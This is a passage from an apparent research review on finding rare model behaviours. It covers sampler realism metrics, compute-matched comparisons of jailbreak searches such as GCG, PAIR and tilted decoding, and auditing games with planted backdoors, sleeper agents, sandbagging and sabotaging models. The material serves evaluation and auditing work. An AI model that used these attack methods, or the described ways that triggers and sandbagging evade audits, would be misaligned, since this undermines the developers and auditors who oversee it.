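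Let p(y | S) be the probability of reply y among the model's genuine hits, and q(y | S) its probability among the sampler's hits. Two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences compare them. The forward divergence measures coverage:

KL(p ‖ q) = average of log [p(y | S) / q(y | S)], for y drawn from the genuine hits.

It is large when the sampler seldom produces replies that are common among the genuine hits. The reverse divergence measures realism:

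KL(q ‖ p) = average of log [q(y | S) / p(y | S)], for y drawn from the sampler's hits.

It is large when the sampler produces hits that the model would hardly ever write. Both are zero if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose 90% of a model's genuine goblin replies are one particular story and the other 10% are one particular metaphor. A sampler that returns only the story has a reverse divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, so its hits are realistic. Its forward divergence would be infinite because it never produces the metaphor. Xun and colleagues cap the log ratio for each reply at 50 so that one missing reply doesn't decide the score, which lowers the forward divergence to 4.9. A second sampler gives the story and the metaphor in the right proportions half of the time, and otherwise writes one nonsense reply that makes up only 10^-20 of the genuine hits. Its coverage is good,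 with a forward divergence of 0.7, but its reverse divergence is about 22.

### Cheap samplers stop improving, and faithful ones cost a lot

Xun and colleagues found no method that was faithful and also needed little computation. Methods that add a system prompt or steer the activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged, improved little after about 100,000 inferences, when their divergences were still high. Fine-tuning the model on genuine hits kept improving with more computation and matched the other methods after about a million inferences. Most of that computation goes into finding the hits by plain sampling, which a sampler is supposed to make unnecessary.

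Five earlier training methods try to avoid this cost by learning from the sampler's own replies as it improves. None clearly beat simple fine-tuning. GFlowNet had a slightly better reverse divergence at its largest budget, but the difference was within the margin of error. The methods failed mostly on the rarest behaviours, where they found few hits to learn from, like the searchers with sparse rewards in the previous section.

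One task shows how different the samplers' hits can be. The user asks for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and a hit is any reply that mentions a goblin, as about one in 9,000 does.

| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward divergence (coverage) | Reverse divergence (realism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on genuine hits | 19% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| GFlowNet | 96% | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| System prompt chosen for realism | 21% | 8.3 | 11.2 |
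| Plain instruction to mention goblins | 11% | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| System prompt chosen for hit rate | 99% | 22.7 | 35.7 |

A genuine hit praised the novel as a testament to human resilience against "sea goblins", among other things. The sampler with the 99% hit rate produced a review that opened "Goblin goblin". That sampler's reverse divergence of 35.7 means that its hits are typically about 10^15 times as likely under the sampler as among the genuine hits. Both system prompts came from the same 1,024 candidates, so the difference comes from how the program chose among them.

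To choose for realism, the program draws 16 replies with each candidate prompt and computes

log(share of hits) + average of [log p(y) − log q(y)] over the hits,

where p(y) is the reply's probability without the system prompt and q(y) its probability with it. This estimates the logarithm of the true hit rate minus the reverse divergence. The true hit rate is the same for every candidate, so the highest score goes to the most realistic one. (The version in the table also adjusts for candidates with few hits.) The calculation needs no genuine hits, which makes it practical for a tester who can see token probabilities. Across the benchmark it was the best of the selection rules compared, and choosing by hit rate was one of the worst.

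Mixing up to 16 system prompts also improved coverage, without making the hits less realistic. Blending each sampler with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, improved both coverage and realism for every method Xun and colleagues tried it on. With a budget of about half a million inferences, lowering the required hit rate from 10% to 1% cut both divergences of the fine-tuned samplers by more than half.

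Poor samplers also give poor estimates of the hit rate when used for importance sampling. With 960 replies, estimates from the best system prompts were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90, and most of the badly matched samplers gave estimates that were too low. Fine-tuning with the largest budget reduced the typical error to a factor of about four.

### Larger models and behaviours that need a judge

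The main benchmark uses a tiny model, replies of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a text search can detect. Xun and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with two behaviours each. They left out the training methods because of the cost. System prompts and steering again had high divergences, and blending with the original model again helped. Steering beat a plain instruction on Gemma but not on Qwen, probably because the behaviours differed. On the small model, steering had always worked for the two behaviours tested on Gemma, em dashes and Chinese characters, but had always failed for goblins, however common they were.

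Another test used two behaviours from WeirdChat, false claims to have a physical body and direct encouragement of suicide, and let the small model write full-length replies. Here a reply counted as a hit only if two language-model judges agreed. Direct encouragement of suicide occurred in about 2.2 of every 10,000 replies, so a single judge that wrongly flagged 1 reply in 1,000 would have produced more than four false hits for each real one.

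Every method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main benchmark, partly because divergences add up over the tokens of a longer reply. The behaviours were also harder to produce. A direct instruction to encourage suicide never reached the required hit rate, and fine-tuning reached it only after the model had overfitted to its training examples. When Xun and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, fine-tuning produced the most realistic hits for both behaviours. All the tests on larger models and judged behaviours used a single user prompt, so they are only limited evidence about other prompts.

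### Using found examples to diagnose or retrain a model

Unrepresentative examples can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a developer tries to stop the small model from mentioning goblins by training it to avoid the hits from the sampler with the 99% hit rate. The training would discourage reviews that open with "Goblin goblin", which the model almost never writes, and might not remove the sea goblins. If the developer then tested the new model with the same sampler, the problem would seem solved.

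Diagnosis has a similar weakness. OpenAI looks for the cause of a behaviour by having one model continue the same text many times, then comparing the internal features that contributed to the continuations with and without the behaviour. If the continuations with the behaviour came from a model told to show it, the comparison might pick out the features that respond to the instructions.

For both purposes, the safest examples are hits that the unmodified model produced. Collecting enough of them is often practical once a search has found a prompt that works. If the behaviour appears in 1% of replies to that prompt, 10,000 new replies from the unmodified model will provide about 100 hits. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million replies would provide about 100, using roughly as much compute as fine-tuning needs to begin matching the less compute-intensive samplers. A sampler is worth building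 when the behaviour is rarer than that or the developer needs many more examples. It can also give a first look at the forms a behaviour might take, as long as the developer checks which of them the unmodified model produces.

When a search finds a prompt, the model's genuine replies to it are representative only of that prompt. To learn how the behaviour usually looks in use, the developer would have to collect examples of it from many prompts and weight each prompt by how often users send something like it. WeirdChat's patterns have no such weights, so a developer who retrains on the catalogue, giving each pattern equal weight, may spend most of the effort on situations that hardly ever arise.

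## Comparing the methods at equal cost and dividing a budget

A tester with a limited budget has to choose among these methods or divide the budget between them. Published success rates are little help, because researchers measure compute in different units. Wu and Hilton allowed each estimator about 65,000 model calls, Rahn and colleagues allowed each search 102,400 queries to the target model, and Wichers and colleagues reported hours of machine time.

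The number of replies behind each success rate varies even more. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual settings of published jailbreak methods. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) takes 500 optimisation steps and then tests one reply. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply, tests up to 90. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request, tests up to 10,000. PAIR and Best-of-N succeed if any reply is harmful.

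Converting a one-reply success rate into a 50-reply rate requires the underlying data. If a method succeeds with 5% of single replies and every request carries the same risk, like the prompts of Model A in the first section, 50 replies will succeed on 92% of requests. If the same few requests always succeed and the rest never do, as with Model B, 50 replies will still succeed on only 5%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They say a comparison is fair only if the two success rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Differences in judges, requests or the target model's settings can violate either condition.

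### A common unit

One remedy is to report the resources each method uses alongside its success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots the success rates of published attacks against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR had a high success rate but used far more tokens than several methods with competitive rates.

Counting arithmetic operations works for a wider range of methods. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights in the model, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Llama 3.1 8B has 7.5 billion weights outside its embeddings, so a 256-token reply takes about 3.8 trillion operations. The table uses one such reply as the unit.

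| Method | Example | Cost in replies |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected sampling | One reply to one prompt | 1 |
| Search by prompting a language model | One PAIR step with a 13-billion-parameter searcher | about 35 |
| Gradient-guided search | One GCG step with 512 candidates | about 92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 400 updates with 64 prompts each | about 128,000 |

The PAIR and GCG figures come from Beyer and colleagues. The last figure is a rough estimate for a training run of 25,600 prompts, like those of Burzyński and colleagues. It assumes the searcher is as large as the target model and prompts are as long as replies. Writing each prompt then takes one unit of compute, the target's reply takes one, and the training pass takes three. Once training ends, a new prompt takes only about one unit.

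None of these figures includes the judge, which can use more computation than writing the reply. In the tests in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), the target models' replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, but the judge read about 2,000 tokens each time. At those lengths, a judge as large as the target model uses about eight times as much computation as writing the reply. A judged reply then takes about nine units, so a GCG step uses as much computation as ten judged replies instead of 92 unjudged ones. If the judge is a simple text search, the figures in the table hold.

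Methods that use the same number of operations can also differ in time and money. Generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently unless the program generates many replies at once. An outside auditor may pay per token and be unable to buy access to gradients.

Ehghaghi and colleagues counted computation this way, including the judge's, to compare three attacks on 200 harmful requests. The attacks were PAIR, GCG and a random choice from eight known jailbreak templates. Against the final version of Tulu 3 8B, an open-weight model, ten steps of GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, PAIR on 79% and the templates on 90%. To succeed on half the requests, PAIR needed about three times as much computation as the templates, and GCG about 20 times as much.

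Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, and the count doesn't include the human effort of inventing the templates. The templates were also designed to defeat refusals, so they would be little use in a search for rhyming replies.

### Optimisation and sampling share one budget

Beyer and colleagues treat the improvement of a prompt and the sampling of replies to it as two uses of the same budget. If a search takes T steps and draws n_t replies to the prompt at step t, the tester chooses T and every n_t to get the most harmful reply possible, subject to

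Σ (cost of step t + n_t × cost of one reply) ≤ B, summed over t = 1 to T.

Most optimisation methods sample only one reply, at the last step, so n_t is zero at every earlier step. For GCG, sampling that reply uses less than 0.01% of the computation.

To find better settings, the team ran five methods on four open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many replies to each prompt, and had a judge model score the replies. From the scored replies, they could then calculate what any division of the budget would have achieved.

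Adding samples raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation, or matched the usual result with up to 100 times less. Stopping optimisation early and drawing 100 to 200 replies matched the usual result with the least computation. For higher levels of harm, the best number of replies was close to 500, the most the team tried. Spreading the replies over the search instead of drawing them all at the end made little difference.

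The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply. The 250 GCG steps take about as much compute as generating 23,000 replies.

| Target model | 1,000 replies, no optimisation | 250 GCG steps, 1 reply | 250 GCG steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 9% | 2% | 11% |
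| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after starting to comply | 9% | 4% | 52% |

Plain sampling beat the usual form of GCG on all four models with less than a twentieth of the compute. GCG followed by 50 replies did better still, but how much the optimisation helped depended on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, each tenfold increase in plain replies added about 16 percentage points to the success rate. If that trend continued, 23,000 plain replies would succeed on about 80% of requests, and GCG would offer no advantage. On the Llama 2 model, each tenfold increase roughly doubled the success rate, so 23,000 replies would succeed on about 25% of requests, half the rate of GCG followed by sampling. These are rough projections because nobody drew that many replies.

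The team also examined how optimisation changes the spread of replies. The judge's scores range from 0 to 1 and tend to cluster. Refusals score below 0.1, replies that comply but are incomplete or irrelevant score about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful replies score above 0.5. GCG made refusals less common, but on most models it hardly changed how harmful the other replies were. A variant that rewards harmful replies directly had the same effect, and it is unclear why.

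Many of the later prompts were no better than the first. Only GCG, and PAIR to a lesser extent, consistently improved their prompts. Some of the apparent progress in such searches may therefore come from sampling another reply at each step rather than from better prompts. A tester can check this by comparing the same number of replies to the first and last prompts.

More replies also give the judge more chances to flag one wrongly. Two people labelled 400 replies that the judge had flagged. They agreed with it on 59% of those from single-reply tests, and on 54% of those that were the only flagged reply in a larger sample. Most of sampling's advantage remained after correcting for these errors, because successful requests usually had several flagged replies. The corrected result still overstates sampling's advantage if the judge tends to misread every reply to a given request in the same way.

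Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, although sampling also helped in a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B. All the requests were openly harmful, so the main obstacle was refusal. For a behaviour such as mentioning goblins, there may be no refusal for the optimiser to remove.

### Getting more from each reply

A large sample of replies to a harmful request is mostly near-identical refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a way to save computation by dropping similar replies before the model finishes them. The program starts 1,024 replies and pauses after 64 tokens. It keeps 256 that are fairly probable and differ from one another, measuring difference by the model's activations. It then extends these by 64 tokens, keeps 64 of the replies, and lets the model write up to 384 more tokens for each.

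The new method takes at most about 106,000 tokens, a fifth of what 1,024 full replies of the same length would need. Its measured running time was 8% to 29% of that for full sampling, depending on the model and the length of the replies. Across four models and four sets of requests, its 64 finished replies included at least one harmful reply for 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 plain replies. Sampling 1,024 plain replies did about as well as the new method.

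The program chooses which replies to keep without using a judge, so it cannot exploit the judge's mistakes. But it can miss behaviour that looks like an ordinary reply. For example, it might discard a reply with one wrong drug dose as a duplicate of the correct version. It also changes how often each kind of reply appears, so the share of hits in its results does not estimate how often the model normally shows the behaviour.

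Hajra and colleagues also compared sampling with prompt search on Qwen2.5-7B. GCG succeeded on 48% of requests and PAIR on 29%, while sampling 16 plain replies succeeded on 49% and sampling 16 diverse replies on 71%. This comparison also used unequal sampling, since GCG had only one reply to its final prompt. When the team drew more replies to GCG's prompts, its success rate rose too.

Their test on the larger Qwen3-32B shows how much a better prompt can help. With the original requests, sampling 64 replies succeeded on 15% of requests, and sampling 1,024 succeeded on 56%. The team then added a short ending to every request that makes the model more likely to agree, which took little extra effort because someone else had already found the ending. With it, a single greedy reply succeeded on 64% of requests, and 64 sampled replies succeeded on 99%.

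### Tilted decoding compared with prompt search

A tester who can see token probabilities can also steer the replies directly. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, add this to Bloom, Anthropic's tool for testing a described behaviour. Their method, LogitTilt, runs the target model twice for every token, once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour. It then draws the token from the softmax of

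log p(token) + β log p(token, given the instruction),

where β sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose β is 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.5 under the instruction gets a weight of 0.005. A token that begins a refusal, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, gets 0.0006. The first token is now about eight times as likely as the second, though normally it is 60 times less likely. The program never picks a token with a normal probability below 1 in 10,000 unless no other token is left.

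The main comparison used Qwen3.5-4B and one behaviour, encouraging self-harm. Each method had 100 scenarios of three exchanges and about the same running time, which allowed eight rounds of plain sampling, seven of revised prompts or five of tilted decoding. A judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the table shows these scores as percentages. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the tokens in its replies.

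| Method | Average behaviour score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| One plain conversation | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Best of eight plain conversations | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Suffix search (BEAST) | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Suffix search (FLRT) | 33.5% | 25.8% |
| Revised prompts | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Tilted decoding | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Revised prompts and tilted decoding | 100.0% | 40.0% |

These are average scores, not hit rates. Every row except the single plain conversation used the full running time. The suffix searches add tokens to the end of the user's message and keep those that make the behaviour more likely. They used their time to improve one conversation per scenario, while plain sampling could choose from eight. Their poor result therefore fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that optimisation without repeated sampling wastes computation.

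Skapars and Manino also counted how many plain replies it took to match the score of one tilted reply to the same message. Over six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The behaviour in the table had the highest number. A tilted reply takes about as much compute as two plain ones, so at the median, tilting reached the same score with about 24 times less compute.

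The high token probabilities are weaker evidence that the replies are realistic. Adding the two log probabilities favours tokens that were already likely, so the tilted model can write very predictable text that is unrepresentative of the hits the original model produces. The high-scoring replies that plain sampling eventually found were different from those tilted decoding had produced. If a model shows a behaviour only after a trigger, the added instruction could also produce the behaviour without the trigger. A tilted reply therefore doesn't confirm that the original model has the behaviour, but it is a reason to sample that model on the same prompt.

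Skapars and Manino used four small target models, with about 3 to 4.5 billion parameters each, and compared the full set of methods on only two of them, with three behaviours. On Gemma-4-E4B, tilted decoding led by 12 to 36 points, but mostly because it allowed somewhat less probable replies. They ran FLRT in its gradient-free version and no other method used gradients, so the results do not show how GCG would have compared.

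The equal running times also exclude tuning. The researchers chose β separately for each model and behaviour, using 15 extra scenarios. Trying all eight nonzero values of β for five rounds would take 600 conversations, more than the 500 in the main run. A tester with many scenarios can spread this work across them, but in a quick check tuning could use most of the budget.

### When optimisation pays for itself

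Suppose an optimiser uses as much compute as 50,000 replies, or about 540 GCG steps, and produces a prompt with a hit rate of 1%. Drawing 300 replies to that prompt gives a 95% chance of at least one hit, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. Whether the optimisation was worth the compute depends on the hit rate without it.

If that rate was already 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 plain replies would have given the same 95% chance, so nearly all of the optimiser's budget was wasted. If the rate was 1 in 10 million, 50,000 plain replies would have had only a 0.5% chance of a hit, so success was likely only with the optimiser.

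In general, let p0 be the hit rate before optimisation, p1 the rate after it, and C the cost of the optimisation in replies. Plain sampling needs about 3/p0 replies for a 95% chance of a hit, so optimisation is cheaper when

3/p0 > C + 3/p1.

With C at 50,000 and p1 at 1%, the two costs are equal when p0 is about 6 in 100,000.

This assumes that the optimiser always succeeds. If it reaches the 1% prompt in only one run out of five, and otherwise achieves nothing, the chance of a hit is 19%. Plain sampling with the same total budget has the same chance of finding a behaviour that occurs at a rate of about 4 in a million, so optimisation is better only for rarer behaviours.

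The better method also depends on how many hits the tester needs. To get 1,000 hits at p0 = 1 in 1,000, a tester would have to draw about a million plain replies. With an optimised prompt, the tester would need 100,000 replies, or the equivalent of 150,000 once the optimisation itself is counted. Optimisation is more efficient in this case, although all its hits come from one prompt.

### A staged order of work

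The tester doesn't know p0 at the start, but a modest sample can show whether it is high enough to make optimisation unnecessary. So it makes sense to begin with undirected sampling and move to methods that need more compute only if it finds too little. With a budget equivalent to 100,000 replies, and a judge that needs almost no compute, one reasonable plan is as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 prompts from D and take one reply to each. This has at least a 95% chance of finding a behaviour with a hit rate of 3 in 10,000 or more, and the tester can check the same replies for other behaviours.
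2. Choose 100 prompts, some with the highest scores so far and some at random, and draw 100 replies to each. If the behaviour appears in 3% of the replies to one of these prompts, this has about a 95% chance of finding it. With enough access, the tester could use diverse or tilted sampling here.
3. Have a language model revise the most promising prompts for 500 steps in all. At 35 units a step, this costs 17,500.
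4. If there are still no hits, and changes to the prompt affect the score, run 500 GCG steps divided among several starting prompts, for 46,000. Then draw 200 replies to each of the ten best prompts from any point in the search, for another 2,000.
5. Use the remaining 14,500 to draw plain replies from the unmodified model to any prompts that worked, and to check the finds.

If the first stage produces many hits, the tester can skip to the last stage. If the judge is a large language model, these numbers have to be smaller, especially in the stages that depend on many replies. Training a searcher by reinforcement learning would exceed this whole budget, so it suits a developer who will reuse the searcher on many behaviours.

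Nobody has tested this order as a whole. The right proportions will vary, and a tester who suspects a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain should spend less on the first two stages. Beyer and colleagues suggest that a program could decide during the search whether to run another optimisation step or sample another reply, depending on which is likely to help more, but they tested only fixed schedules.

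### What to report when nothing turns up

If an undirected sample contains no hits, the tester should report the upper bound on the hit rate, adjusted for the share of hits the judge misses. The report should also state the evidence for that share, the input distribution and the sampling temperature.

A failed guided search gives no such bound, because it doesn't sample from D. Readers can judge how thorough it was only if the tester reports the starting prompts, the number of steps, the replies drawn to each prompt and the total computation, including tuning and judging. It also helps to report the highest score, how it changed during the search, and whether the same search, with the same budget, can find a behaviour that the tester knows is there. A score that was still rising when the budget ran out suggests that a longer search might have succeeded, while one that never rose suggests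 that the search had no signal to guide it.

Even when a search finds something, its success rate at a single compute budget can be misleading. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot the share of successful requests against the computation used. When they attacked two versions of Qwen3-4B with PAIR, the version with extra safety training was easier to break at small budgets but harder at large ones, so the models' ranking depended on the budget.

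## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

When a search finds nothing, either the model doesn't have the behaviour or the search missed it. Researchers can't tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours. They therefore train a known behaviour into a model and count how often a search misses it.

The usual design is an auditing game. A red team trains the models, and a blue team examines them without knowing what the red team did. The rules set the blue team's time limit and access, such as whether it can study the models' weights or only chat with them. A good game includes some harmless models, because otherwise the blue team could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

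The results of these tests help testers interpret a clean audit, meaning one that finds nothing. Suppose an audit catches 60% of planted behaviours of a certain kind and never raises a false alarm. If a new model had a 20% chance of having such a behaviour, a clean audit lowers that to about 9%. But a game with only a few planted behaviours gives a rough estimate of the detection rate. An audit that catches all three behaviours in a game could have a true detection rate as low as 37%, since an audit with that rate would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

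### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues built the best-known models with planted behaviour for their 2024 sleeper-agent study. The models behaved normally until a trigger appeared. In one set-up, a tag suggesting that the model was in deployment made it respond with a hateful phrase.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that such behaviours survived ordinary safety training and even adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then train the model to respond well to them. The search may miss the real trigger and find other prompts that set off the behaviour by accident. Training on those prompts can then teach the model to tell them apart from the trigger, so the next search of the same kind finds nothing even though the behaviour is still there. Adversarial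 testing can therefore show that a model is capable of a behaviour without showing what triggers it, and a clean result after retraining may only mean that the trigger has become harder to find.

### The 2023 contest: inputs that work but are not the trigger

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers trained small open models to write 100 particular harmful texts, such as damaging computer commands, in response to triggers. Each text had ten triggers, many of them ordinary-looking sentences. Contestants received all 100 texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

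The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores, each from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output on the submitted strings matched the harmful text. The other measured how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers.

| Method | Match to harmful text | Match to planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GBDA | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), standard version | 0.07 | 0.11 |
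| ARCA, another token-swapping search | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The winning team could make the model write almost any of the texts, but its strings resembled the planted triggers barely more than would be expected by chance. According to Maloyan and colleagues, random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the contest, puts the random score at 0.14. It also suggests that the gap between the two scores would widen in larger models, though nobody has tested this.

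*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) explains the method that won the smaller-model track. GCG normally gives every token of the target text equal weight. But when a model always picks its most likely token, one wrong token can make the rest of the reply diverge from the target, so the winning team changed the score to concentrate on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to produce a target text from 120 seconds to 17. The large gap between the two GCG rows in the table shows that poor tuning can make a good search method look useless in a comparison.

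The team also found that a search for one text's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different text, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They did not find out why, but the speedup suggests that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model.

Better optimisation couldn't recover the planted triggers, because other inputs scored higher. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise it moved to a nearby string that made the harmful text even more likely. The number of possible strings adds to the problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of them produced a given text, there would still be about 10^17 working strings, compared with only ten planted triggers.

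This matters when a developer wants to know who could set off the behaviour. A string of jumbled tokens shows that the model can write the harmful text, but the planted trigger could be a sentence that users type by accident. Training the model to ignore the jumbled string might leave the real trigger intact. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later contest on code-writing models that kept both scores and limited each trigger to ten tokens.

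The contestants also had help that a real auditor would lack. They knew the exact harmful texts, had examples of the triggers and could study the model from before the training. But they had to find the exact trigger. Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier just to detect that someone has tampered with a model, though the contest did not test that.

### The 2024 contest: near-exact recoveries

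Entrants in a contest the following year came much closer to the planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of Llama 2 7B that refused harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. Each model had its own string, which worked on any request. Entrants looked for endings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model.

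Lower scores meant more harmful replies. The average scores for the five models summed to 12.0 with no ending added and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best three of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. The runner-up found one planted string exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

The top two entrants compared the models' embeddings, reasoning that training on a trigger would shift the embeddings of its tokens. For four of the models, the winning team used this comparison to cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates, then tried random combinations of them. The third-placed team, which did not compare embeddings, combined and mutated its best strings, as in biological evolution, and improved them with GCG.

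Only one submitted string produced more harmful replies than the planted one, and the two shared no tokens. The planted strings were therefore close to the best inputs anyone found, unlike in 2023, so a search for the highest score was more likely to lead towards them. The organisers had also made the triggers strong by including them in a quarter of the training examples. Contestants received a hint that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Comparing embeddings required several models that differed mainly in their triggers, which Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The good results may therefore not carry over to a single suspicious model with a weaker trigger.

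### Auditing games with open-ended searches

The contests gave the searcher a known output to aim for, but in 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game in which the auditors didn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even if users would not want it. Three of the four teams could study the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective by combining that evidence with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not discover it. The result suggests that access matters a good deal, but one team's failure isn't enough to show how much.

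Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic had AI agents replay it instead. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. A program that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain this gain, since four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new one.

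Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours tested, the true detection rate for similar ones could be from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested how well auditors recognise harmless models. They gave a blue team of auditors five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding what they could do on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models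 and flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

In a second, 80-hour phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. This exposed the model that the team had missed, but the training sometimes improved the harmless models too. The team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer could therefore remove sandbagging with such training without being able to tell which models had it.

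An easier test gave a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on two harmless models and three that sabotaged the company's work. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide this. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to examine the results correctly identified all five models.

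The automated report by itself exposed only one saboteur. Petri's judge had correctly flagged clear sabotage by the other two, but their average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models, which also behaved erratically. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A rare behaviour barely changes an average over thousands of transcripts, so testers should read the worst cases as well as compare averages.

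### AuditBench

*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent research, points out that games with a handful of models cannot show whether a tool works in general or only on models built in one way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, planting each of 14 behaviours in four models that they trained differently.

One behaviour is writing code that only fits the test cases, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. A third, called contextual optimism, is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely disclose these behaviours when asked. Some of the behaviours are common, though. Flattery appears in almost every reply, so an agent can find it through ordinary conversation. Contextual optimism is closer to a hidden behaviour in the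 sense used so far, because the model behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic.

An investigator agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the target model whichever tools it had. It ended each run by submitting up to ten guesses, and a judge counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The results do not measure false alarms, because the scoring ignores wrong guesses and all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

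The tools fell into three groups.

- Simple black-box tools let the agent write the first words of the target's reply, have the target continue plain text, or have it write the user's side of a conversation. The agent could also read the results of a Petri run.
- Scaffolded black-box tools had a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts for one of the first three methods. They ran all the prompts on the target and gave the agent the results.
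- White-box tools showed or changed the target's activations. For example, sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles are language models that describe activations in words.

In March 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with chat alone, and in more than half with the scaffolded versions of text continuation and user writing. They later corrected an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the scaffolded black-box tools still did best overall.

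White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. The table shows results for one of the four models with that behaviour.

| Tools besides chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Scaffolded reply openings | 15 |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 15 |

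The sparse autoencoders showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But none of the white-box tools helped with contextual optimism. The scaffolded user-writing tool exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Those models had been trained on material about Anthropic researchers, so when they wrote the user's messages, they often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic. Their messages therefore included a trigger that a searcher would have been unlikely to guess, and the agent could then compare how the target treated people from different companies.

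### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, partly because it called the tools too rarely. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version writes a varied batch of prompts automatically, so the agent doesn't have to keep thinking of new ones. It reliably exposed some behaviours that came to light in only about 15% of runs with the simple tool. Its advantage therefore came from broader sampling as well as from the kind of access.

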